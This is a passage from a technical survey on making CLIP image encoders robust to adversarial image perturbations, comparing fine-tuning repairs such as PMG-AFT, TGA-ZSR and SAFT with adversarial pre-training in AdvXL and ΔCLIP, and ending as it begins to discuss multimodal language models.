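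The robust gain did not clearly extend to a larger model. With a ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 57.2% clean and 24.7% robust accuracy over 12 datasets, and FARE averaged 54.5% and 25.5%. The tissue dataset PCAM again distorts the robust average. Guessing gives 50% on PCAM, but under attack QT-AFT scored 28.4% and FARE 48.0%. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads in robust accuracy by 24.3% to 23.5%, a small advantage for a method that required captioning more than a million images.

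### Penalties for leaving the original model

Another way to limit distortion is to keep the images and labels but penalise the model for changing its answers. In PMG-AFT, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add two penalties to TeCoA's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P^{0}_{\text{adv}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. P_adv and P_clean give the new model's class probabilities for the attacked and clean images, and P⁰_adv gives the original CLIP's class probabilities for the attacked image. The first penalty keeps the new model close to the original, and the second resembles the consistency term in TRADES. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 1.

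They added the penalties one at a time to a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and averaged the scores over 16 datasets, using PGD-10 attacks with a perturbation limit of 1/255.

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the penalty towards the original CLIP | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both penalties | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The penalty for differing from the original model recovered 11.3 points of clean accuracy, almost all that TeCoA had lost. Adding the consistency penalty then raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. Since only the loss function changed, this is direct evidence that moving away from the original model causes much of the drop in clean accuracy.

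Later groups found smaller gains from PMG-AFT over TeCoA. When Yu and colleagues trained both methods on TinyImageNet, PMG-AFT had 46.60% clean accuracy and TeCoA 45.81%, a gain of 0.8 points instead of the original 8.7. The gain under AutoAttack was 4.2 points. In the ImageNet comparison by *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, PMG-AFT gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT did better in all these comparisons, but the size of the gain varies too much between training set-ups for the original figure to be a reliable estimate.

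Penalties can also apply to image features instead of output probabilities. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues penalised the ℓ2 distance between features, clean accuracy fell to 38.32% and robust accuracy to 22.90%, both worse than TeCoA. But in AdvFLYP, the feature penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* attributes the difference to noisy web pairs, which may lead to attacks that distort the features more. A simpler possibility is that the penalties had different effective strengths, since AdvFLYP first scales all vectors to length 1. No experiment has separated these explanations.

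### Text-guided attention and the choice of attack

Yu and colleagues' method, TGA-ZSR, penalises changes in which parts of an image CLIP associates with the correct label. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image before combining them. Multiplying each patch's vector by the vector for "a photo of a dog" gives a map of where the image matches the phrase. In their examples, an attack moved the area of strongest match from the animal's head to the background or another object.

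TGA-ZSR adds two penalties to the classification loss. One compares the new model's map for the attacked image with the original CLIP's map for the clean image. The other compares the two models' maps for the clean image. In the component test, clean accuracy rose from 44.97% to 49.96% with the first penalty and to 56.48% with both. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255 rose from 29.45% to 31.71% and then to 41.96%.

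A gain of more than ten points in robust accuracy from a penalty on clean images is surprising, and stronger attacks do not support it. Under AutoAttack, Yu and colleagues' model scored 30.86%, almost the same as PMG-AFT's 30.78%, and they acknowledge that the improvement is limited. They also reduced the weight of the clean-image penalty from 0.05 to 0.009 for that test, so the score comes from a different model than the PGD result. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and measured 37.93% robust accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Nearly every image that withstood PGD therefore had a harmful perturbation that PGD missed, which is a sign of the gradient masking discussed earlier. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* also reports a low AutoAttack score for TGA-ZSR at 4/255, 10.3% compared with 21.8% for TeCoA.

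### When the original features are fragile

The original CLIP has almost no robustness, so its features must depend partly on patterns that an attacker can reverse. A penalty that preserves those features on clean images may also preserve this weakness.

Suppose that one number in the original image vector equals 0.15 for a certain clean image, and that an attacker can shift it by 0.3 in either direction. The new encoder may keep a fraction a of this number, between 0 and 1. The greatest distance from the original value under attack is then

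$$(1-a)\times 0.15 + a\times 0.3 = 0.15 + 0.15a$$

Training on this distance alone sets a to zero, which discards the fragile number. Adding a penalty of weight μ on the change in the clean value, (1 − a) × 0.15, makes the total 0.15(1 + μ) + 0.15(1 − μ)a. Training still discards the number if μ is below 1, but keeps it in full if μ is above 1, which lets the attacker reverse its sign. If the attacker could shift the number by only 0.05, training would keep it with or without the penalty. Holding a model to its old features is therefore harmful only where an attack can shift a feature by more than its useful signal.

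PMG-AFT has a related problem because its first penalty trains the new model to match the original CLIP's predictions on attacked images. The two models are identical at the start of fine-tuning, so any attack that fools the new model also fools the original, and the penalty pulls the new model towards wrong predictions. This pull may weaken as the models diverge, because an attack on one may not fool the other.

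Results differ on whether FARE, which holds the model to the original vectors most directly, is less robust than TeCoA. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that FARE had the highest clean accuracy of any fine-tuned model but only 20.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 32.17% for TeCoA. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on TinyImageNet, with 19.78% for FARE and 26.55% for TeCoA. However, Schlarmann and colleagues had found almost no difference at 1/255, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports similar robustness for the two at 4/255.

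The training attack may explain why the comparisons disagree. The two that favoured TeCoA used two PGD steps, while those that found a tie used ten. When FARE's training begins, the clean image's vector lies exactly on its target, so the gradient there is zero and an attack that starts from the unaltered image loses its first step. That loss would matter much more in a two-step attack than in a ten-step one. Learning rates and other settings also differed, so this remains a hypothesis.

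In AdvFLYP, the feature penalty raised clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy (34.94% before, 35.01% after). A moderate penalty can therefore protect useful features without measurably reducing robustness. A direct test of the idea would measure how fragile each original feature was and then vary how firmly the model had to keep it, but none of these experiments did this.

### Training only a few parameters

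Freezing a pre-trained model's weights does not necessarily preserve its accuracy. Visual prompt tuning freezes all the original weights and only adds learned values to the input, but in the TinyImageNet experiments of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it gave lower clean and robust accuracy than training the whole image encoder. With TeCoA's loss, visual prompts halved the model's clean accuracy to 28.50%, compared with 46.99% after full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 18.27% with visual prompts and 26.96% with full fine-tuning. PMG-AFT's penalties raised the prompts' clean accuracy to 36.03% and their robust accuracy to 22.74%, still well below full fine-tuning.

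Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 32, LoRA trains only a 768 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 768 matrix, which have 49,152 entries between them. This restricts every change to the large matrix to a combination of only 32 patterns.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, proposed changing a small number of the original weights directly. Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training to score every weight θᵢ in the main matrices by the average size of its gradient on attacked images:

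$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big|\Big]$$

It then trains the 5% of weights with the highest scores and leaves the rest at their pre-trained values. In a ViT-B classifier, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size during adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

The table compares SAFT with LoRA and full fine-tuning in that classifier, under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The models are pre-trained on ImageNet and tested on the dataset used for fine-tuning. They are not CLIP models, so the results do not measure zero-shot accuracy.

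| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 58.82% | 14.92% |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 55.53% | 4.89% |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 54.40% | 14.34% |

SAFT nearly matched the robustness of full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points lower on TinyImageNet. Wang, Ding and Wang suggest that the frozen weights leave the model less freedom to fit clean images. With the TRADES loss, SAFT did slightly better than full fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images (87.00% against 86.24%) and slightly worse under AutoAttack (41.04% against 41.38%).

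Accuracy depended heavily on which weights were trained. Training a random 5% gave 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% under PGD-20, compared with 82.55% and 44.41% for SAFT. Choosing weights by their gradients on clean images gave only 54.33% and 25.36%. These runs differed only in the selection rule, so they directly test its effect. The selection is still imperfect, because by the tenth epoch only about 56% of the chosen weights would have been chosen again.

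On data from other sources, limiting the trainable weights gave higher robustness but lower clean accuracy than full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes, SAFT had 28.20% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 25.05% for full fine-tuning. Its clean accuracy was 70.00%, compared with 72.80%. The same pattern appeared on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The effect of a short schedule is harder to judge. AdvFLYP improved with more data, but these experiments did not vary the number of updates while holding the number of distinct images constant. The two-epoch and ten-epoch versions of TeCoA in the previous section also differed in the strength of their training attacks. A short schedule may give a model too little time to become robust, but it may also prevent further distortion. The available comparisons do not show which effect is larger.

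### How the repairs compare

The table gives each repair's change in percentage points relative to the stated baseline. The changes are averages over several datasets, except in the last two rows, which concern ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10. Training and test budgets are equal throughout.

| Repair and baseline | Tested by | Budget | Attack | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
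|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT, against TeCoA | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 1/255 | AutoAttack | +8.7 | +7.6 |
| PMG-AFT, against TeCoA | Yu and colleagues | 1/255 | AutoAttack | +0.8 | +4.2 |
| PMG-AFT, against TeCoA | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 1/255 | AutoAttack | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| TGA-ZSR, against TeCoA | Yu and colleagues | 1/255 | PGD-100 | +10.6 | +14.0 |
| TGA-ZSR, against TeCoA | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 1/255 | AutoAttack | +1.9 | −32.1 |
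| AdvFLYP without penalties, against TeCoA | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 1/255 | AutoAttack | +2.9 | +2.8 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties, against TeCoA | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 1/255 | AutoAttack | +4.5 | +5.6 |
| Captions, against labels, both with FARE | *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | 4/255 | AutoAttack | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| SAFT, against LoRA | Wang, Ding and Wang | 8/255 | AutoAttack | +3.0 | +3.0 |
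| SAFT, against full fine-tuning | Wang, Ding and Wang | 8/255 | AutoAttack | −2.5 | +0.5 |

Most of the CLIP results use a budget of 1/255, and success at that budget is weak evidence of success at larger ones. AdvFLYP, for example, fell from 37.74% at 1/255 to 3.98% at 4/255. Results without AutoAttack need even more caution, because a weaker attack can make even an undefended model look partly robust. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP had 17.38% robust accuracy under PGD-10 but only 1.74% under AutoAttack.

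## Adversarial pre-training on web-scale data

The repairs in the previous section start from a CLIP model whose features are already fragile, and are meant to replace those features without losing the useful ones. Adversarial pre-training uses attacked images while the model is still forming its features, so it should have less to unlearn. The model also trains on attacked versions of almost everything that appears on the web, whereas TeCoA and FARE train on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet causes severe overfitting because the dataset is so narrow. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* falls between the two approaches, treating adversarial fine-tuning as a continuation of pre-training but using only a million web pairs.

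The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, cite a small CIFAR-10 network that takes one hour to train normally and can take more than 20 hours adversarially. They propose leaving the large model unchanged and passing its inputs through a small robust network first. Kumano suggests instead that a large developer could pay for adversarial pre-training once and recover the money by licensing the model, which users could adapt cheaply to their own tasks.

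### AdvXL: small images and weak attacks first

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that made adversarial training on web-scale data computationally practical. Previously, the largest adversarially trained image networks had about 200 million parameters and were usually trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. AdvXL scaled this to a billion parameters and more than a billion images.

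1. Take a CLIP text encoder that has already had ordinary training and freeze it. Its vector for an image's caption replaces the class label.
2. For most of the training, shrink the images to 112 by 112 pixels (84 by 84 in some of the largest runs) and attack them with a single gradient step.
3. For a short final stage, use images of 224 by 224 pixels and three-step attacks.

Throughout, training updates only the image encoder, using CLIP's contrastive loss on the attacked images.

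Shrinking the images saves computation by reducing the number of patches to process, from 196 to 49 per image when patches are 16 pixels wide. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) had found that larger encoders need fewer patches during ordinary training. A follow-up, *CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023), dropped half the patches during the final stage. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points for the largest model, a ViT-H/14, and by 1.8 points for the smallest.

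Wang, Li and colleagues tested each shortcut on a ViT-B/16, a fairly small transformer, trained on ImageNet alone, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. Training on full-size images throughout gave 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the long first stage cut the computation to a quarter and gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saved as much computation but gave only 67.3% and 46.5%, probably because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene.

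The short final stage is essential. Without it, the model trained on shrunken images had 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy. Adding it raised these by 4.5 and 13.2 points but took about 60% more computation. Using the same computation for a longer first stage gave much worse results.

The strength of the attacks in each stage affects accuracy differently. The table shows the same ViT-B/16 with different numbers of attack steps.

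| Steps in the first stage | Steps in the final stage | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

With the network, data and schedule held constant, increasing the attack from one step to three in the final stage lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.9 points, so the trade-off remains. Stronger attacks in the first stage lower clean accuracy by 1.2 points without improving robustness. Differences of about a point could come from chance or from the attack's step size, which also changed, but there is no sign that a long first stage needs strong attacks.

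### What improved with scale

Wang, Li and colleagues then enlarged the model, the dataset and the training schedule. ImageNet-21K extends ImageNet to about 13 million images in roughly 19,000 classes. DataComp-1B is a filtered collection of about 1.3 billion image–text pairs from the web. The table gives the number of images seen in the first stage, counting repeats, and the total computation relative to the first row.

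| Model | Data besides ImageNet | Images seen | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 3 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 13 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
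| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 53 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rises by 9.9 points and robust accuracy by 15.2. The natural error, the share of images the model gets wrong even without an attack, falls from 26.6% to 16.7%. The boundary error, the share it gets wrong only under attack, falls from 20.4% to 15.1%. Scale therefore reduced both errors, whereas changing the weight in TRADES reduces one and increases the other.

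With training on ImageNet alone, robust accuracy rose from 53.0% for ViT-B to 55.0% for ViT-L, but was 54.8% for ViT-H, which needed more than three times as much computation as ViT-L. With ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, ViT-H's robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher than ViT-L's. Adding ImageNet-21K without training for longer raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.1 points and its clean accuracy by 0.8. These results fit the earlier evidence that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one.

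Wang, Li and colleagues added a brief training stage with 336-pixel images for their final models and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. The largest, a ViT-g/14, reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy. The best earlier model in their comparison reached 78.9% and 59.6%, but used about a sixteenth of the computation. The ViT-g/14 also did better against types of attack not used in training. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, compared with previous bests of 56.2% and 33.8% for models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

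Increasing model size alone again helped little at this scale. The ViT-g/14 used 60% more computation than a ViT-H/14 trained the same way, but its clean accuracy was identical and its robust accuracy was only 1.2 points higher.

AdvXL shows that clean and robust accuracy can rise together, but it does not show that adversarial training sacrifices less clean accuracy at larger scale. Ordinary models also improve with more data. In *CLIPA-v2*, Li, Wang and Xie raised a ViT-H/14's clean ImageNet accuracy from 72.8% to 77.9% by using a larger web dataset and a longer training schedule. Measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training would require an ordinary model for each row of the table, and Wang, Li and colleagues' scaling comparison has none. AdvXL's training data also included ImageNet images, so its scores are not zero-shot and do not measure how well the model handles new tasks.

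### ΔCLIP: training a robust CLIP from the start

ΔCLIP (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of general ability because it is a zero-shot model. It has a ViT-H/14 image encoder and was trained on DataComp-1B. Half of its captions came from the web and half from a model that had described the same images in more detail. Wang, Xie and colleagues also added a second loss for generating captions, because early experiments suggested that it improved both clean and robust accuracy.

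| Stage | Image size | Patches per image | Attack | Budget | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 64 | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 256 | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 576 | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The last stage uses 336-pixel images because Wang, Xie and colleagues wanted to use the encoder in LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. As in AdvXL, the text encoder was trained normally beforehand and stayed frozen.

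Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Counting the image patches processed in each pass gives a rough estimate of the computation. With one pass per attack step and one for the weight update, an image requires 3 × 64 = 192 patch passes in the first stage and 5 × 576 = 2,880 in the last. The whole run required about 1.9 trillion patch passes, just over half of them in the first stage. The same schedule without attacks would need about 0.53 trillion, so the attacks increased the image encoder's computation by a factor of about 3.5. That is less than the five to ten times that Wang, Xie and colleagues give as typical for adversarial training, because most of the attacks had only two steps. Using 336-pixel images and four-step attacks throughout would have required almost nine times as many patch passes as the actual run.

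Li, Wang and Xie estimate that training their best ViT-H/14 without adversarial attacks took 8,640 A100 GPU-hours, or about $13,600 at 2023 cloud prices. Training a CLIP model of the largest size from the open-source project OpenCLIP took about 232,000 hours and cost $366,000. If attacks multiply the cost of an efficient run by three or four, adversarial pre-training of a CLIP model is cheaper than some ordinary runs that organisations have already paid for. The same multiplier would add far more expense for the much larger models that companies now train.

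### Results on ordinary images and under attack

Wang, Xie and colleagues report superior robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance" and suggest that their models can often replace ordinary CLIP directly. The next table shows the evidence for nine datasets. The two ordinary models, the 336-pixel version of OpenAI's CLIP and an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, both use a ViT-L/14, which is smaller than ΔCLIP's encoder. Attacks have a budget of 4/255.

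| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 83.4% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 80.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.7% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% | 62.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% |
| Aircraft | 33.3% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
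| Flowers | 78.2% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Pets | 93.6% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| Average | 72.7% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

Average accuracy on clean images is almost equal, and ΔCLIP's average robust accuracy is more than twice FARE's 24% on the same datasets. The most striking result is on Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP keeps 96% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 20% for FARE. Telling car models apart depends on small details, so this result shows that robustness is also possible for fine distinctions. ΔCLIP does less well on the CIFAR datasets, where it keeps 72% and 56% of its clean accuracy.

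However, equal averages do not mean that adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy. ΔCLIP has a larger image encoder than both ordinary models and was trained on different data. The data can matter a great deal, since the two ordinary models differ by 10 points on Stanford Cars although their encoders are the same size. Adversarial training could have lowered ΔCLIP's clean accuracy, and the larger encoder and different data could have made up the loss.

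### A closer clean control

Wang, Xie and colleagues may have nearly built a matched clean control for ΔCLIP. They first trained the text encoder on clean data "with the same schedule", and CLIP training normally also produces an image encoder. Their comparison tables do not include a clean model trained this way.

The best ViT-H/14 in *CLIPA-v2* is the nearest published substitute. Two of its three authors also worked on ΔCLIP, and the recipes are similar.

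| | ΔCLIP | CLIPA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-H/14 | ViT-H/14 |
| Images | DataComp-1B | DataComp-1B |
| Synthetic captions and captioning loss | yes | no |
| First stage | 5.12 billion at 112 pixels | 12.8 billion at 84 pixels |
| Second stage | 512 million at 224 pixels | 512 million at 224 pixels |
| Third stage | 128 million at 336 pixels | 128 million at 336 pixels |
| Attacks during training | yes | no |

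Both papers report zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and five variants of it. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | CLIPA-v2, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP minus CLIPA-v2 | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 81.8% | 74.8% | −7.0 | 60.0% |
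| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% | −8.9 | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 82.7% | 46.1% | −36.6 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 94.4% | 91.3% | −3.1 | 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 77.4% | 63.3% | −14.1 | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% | −4.5 | 57.4% |

ΔCLIP scores 1.8 points lower than OpenAI's older and smaller model on ImageNet and 7.3 points higher on sketches. It is less accurate on all six datasets than an ordinary model of its own size trained on the same images. The claim of little or no loss of accuracy may be fair for someone replacing OpenAI's CLIP, except on some kinds of photograph, but it is not a fair measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

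Some of the seven-point loss on ImageNet may come from ΔCLIP's shorter first stage. When Li, Wang and Xie increased the number of images seen from 2.56 billion to 12.8 billion on another dataset, a ViT-H/14's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.9%. The number for ΔCLIP was 5.12 billion, and interpolating between those results suggests that the shorter stage would lower accuracy by about two points. That estimate may be too high, because ΔCLIP's first stage used larger images and, excluding attack steps, the two encoders processed similar numbers of patches.

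*CLIPA-v2* lists six ordinary models trained on DataComp-1B, some of which use the smaller ViT-L/14. They all scored at least 79.2% on ImageNet, 71.1% on ObjectNet and 69.6% on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP scored 4.4, 7.8 and 23.5 points below these minimums. On renditions and sketches, it scored slightly above the lowest of the six, so the loss of accuracy there is small and could come from other differences in training.

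The attacks used in training probably cause most of ΔCLIP's accuracy loss on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP scored 36.6 points below CLIPA-v2, and the advantage that OpenAI's private data gives CLIP on this dataset cannot explain the gap, because ΔCLIP and CLIPA-v2 trained on the same public images. TeCoA, FARE and AdvFLYP also lost much of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, possibly because their training data was narrow, but ΔCLIP's dataset was more than a thousand times as large as AdvFLYP's. The larger attack budget of 8/255 in ΔCLIP's final stage may have increased its loss, though nobody has published a version without that change.

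ΔCLIP and CLIPA-v2 are nearly equal at matching images with captions. Their scores for finding the right caption are 68.4 and 67.2 on COCO, and 90.7 and 90.3 on Flickr30k. However, ΔCLIP also trained on synthetic captions, which can considerably improve retrieval and so may hide a loss from adversarial training. In *CLIPS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) released an ordinary ViT-H/14 for 224-pixel images, trained on the same recaptioned dataset. Testing it alongside ΔCLIP would help to separate the effect of the captions from that of the attacks.

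The comparison with fine-tuning also lacks a control. ΔCLIP differs from the TeCoA and FARE models in encoder size, images, captions and final budget, as well as in when adversarial training began. Applying FARE to CLIPA-v2's ViT-H/14 would show how much of ΔCLIP's robustness depends on adversarial training from the start. Encoder size is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on Stanford Cars, 88.0% against 12.7%, but the contribution of pre-training is less certain on other datasets.

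### The failure on satellite images

ΔCLIP's clearest failure is on EuroSAT, where it correctly classifies 37.8% of the unaltered satellite images, while both ordinary models exceed 61%. Under attack, ΔCLIP's accuracy is 5.0%, which is worse than random guessing.

The overfitting that Wang, Xie and colleagues blame for the losses of TeCoA and FARE cannot be the whole explanation, because ΔCLIP did not train on a narrow dataset. AdvFLYP, which also uses web images, lost accuracy on EuroSAT as well. Types of land, such as pasture and crops, can differ mainly in faint texture and colour, which a robust network may miss, as it may in low-contrast photographs. Satellite pictures may also be too rare on the web for the model to have learned more robust cues. No experiment has tested either explanation, but ΔCLIP's good average may not apply to satellite, medical or other specialised images.

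### When robust pre-training is worth the cost

A developer with labelled data for a particular task can instead start from an ordinary model and fine-tune it adversarially. In the rankings of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robustly pre-trained models took the first three places when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer, but placed no higher than ninth out of 80 after 50 passes of full fine-tuning.

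Fine-tuning with less compute also gave much worse results. Averaged over clean, corrupted and attacked images, the highest accuracy was about 66% after full fine-tuning, 43% after training only the final layer and 41% after five passes. Robust pre-training therefore gives the best results when compute is limited, but it does not make up for the lack of full fine-tuning.

Robust pre-training also benefited less from larger networks. Moving from medium networks (25 to 30 million parameters) to large ones (80 to 90 million) improved the overall score by 12% with robust pre-training and 43% with ordinary supervised pre-training. The guide attributes this partly to the medium robust networks already doing well. But all the robust networks in the guide had been pre-trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and on that dataset AdvXL's largest model was no more robust than the next largest until Wang,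 Li and colleagues added more images. The smaller gain may therefore reflect too little data rather than a general limit of robust pre-training.

The best architecture may also depend on scale. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did best in the guide. In AdvXL's tests on ImageNet alone, a convolutional network slightly outperformed a transformer, with 54.2% robust accuracy against 53.0%. When larger versions of both were trained on LAION-400M, the transformer led by 62.2% to 58.5%. Rankings from small experiments are therefore unreliable for choosing a model to pre-train on web-scale data.

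Ordinary training on more images is an inefficient substitute for training on attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They overlaid patterns, pasted in objects, corrupted the images and changed their style, then measured how often these changes made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Ten times as much training data reduced this rate by about 3.2 points, and ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 13.4. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

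These tests did not use the small, optimised perturbations that adversarial training defends against. OpenAI's CLIP has almost no accuracy on images with such perturbations, even though it was trained on 400 million images.

### Why unlimited data may not remove the trade-off

Kumano's theory shows that still larger runs need not recover the clean accuracy that ΔCLIP loses, so the loss may not be due only to too little data. The theory concerns transformers that learn in context, which means they use labelled examples in their input to classify a new item without changing their weights. Adversarial pre-training covers many such tasks, and in each one only the new item is attacked, not the labelled examples.

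Every task has two classes of normally distributed data. The features have the same means μ (multiplied by the label, +1 or −1) and covariance Σ in all tasks, but each task rotates them in a different random direction, so the model has to work out the direction from the examples. For an ℓ2 attacker with total budget ρ, the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy gives the unrotated features the weights

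$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. It is the solution of τ‖w‖ = ρ. Without an attacker, the formula divides each feature's mean by its variance, so a small but very consistent feature can get a large weight. A large τ makes differences in variance matter less, and the features with the largest means dominate.

Suppose there are two independent features. Feature A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and feature B has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. On clean data, B is the better predictor because its mean is three standard deviations from zero. However, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reverse B but not A. The formula then gives τ = 0.68.

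| Classifier | Weight on A | Weight on B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data | 1 | 30 | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| Best under attack | 0.60 | 0.44 | 88.8% | 72.5% |

The conflict in this example comes from the data distribution and the perturbation budget, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, so it does not depend on the size of the training set. More data helps a model find the weights in the second row, but it cannot make those weights the best on clean data too.

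Kumano proved that adversarial pre-training finds the best robust classifier for unseen tasks of this kind, if the transformer has enough layers and both the number of pre-training tasks and the number of examples per task grow without limit. Ordinary pre-training does not, even with unlimited data, unless the relevant features all have the same variance. The theory therefore supports the idea that robustness can carry over to new tasks, but it also predicts a lasting loss of clean accuracy. Robust classification also needs more examples in the prompt. One example is enough to get within a given distance of the best possible error on clean data, but the number needed to get equally close under attack grows as √d, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar result for ordinary training sets.

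Kumano also trained six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes they had not seen. On TinyImageNet, adversarial pre-training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, since the two classes were equally common, so the adversarially trained model had almost no ability to classify attacked TinyImageNet images. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

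The proofs cover simplified transformers and tasks that share one set of means and variances. Photographs of cars, pets and farmland do not obviously share such a structure. In October 2026, Kumano wrote that the practical value of robust models at the scale of modern pre-training was still unknown, and called on organisations with enough computing power to test it.

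## Robust image encoders inside multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can describe an image or answer questions about it in free text. Many of these models use CLIP's image encoder, so the effects of adversarial training on the encoder carry over to their captions and answers. Most of the research uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, which works in three steps:

1. The image encoder turns the image into one vector per patch. A 336-pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives 576 vectors.
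2. A small network, the projection layer, converts each vector into the form in which the language model represents words.
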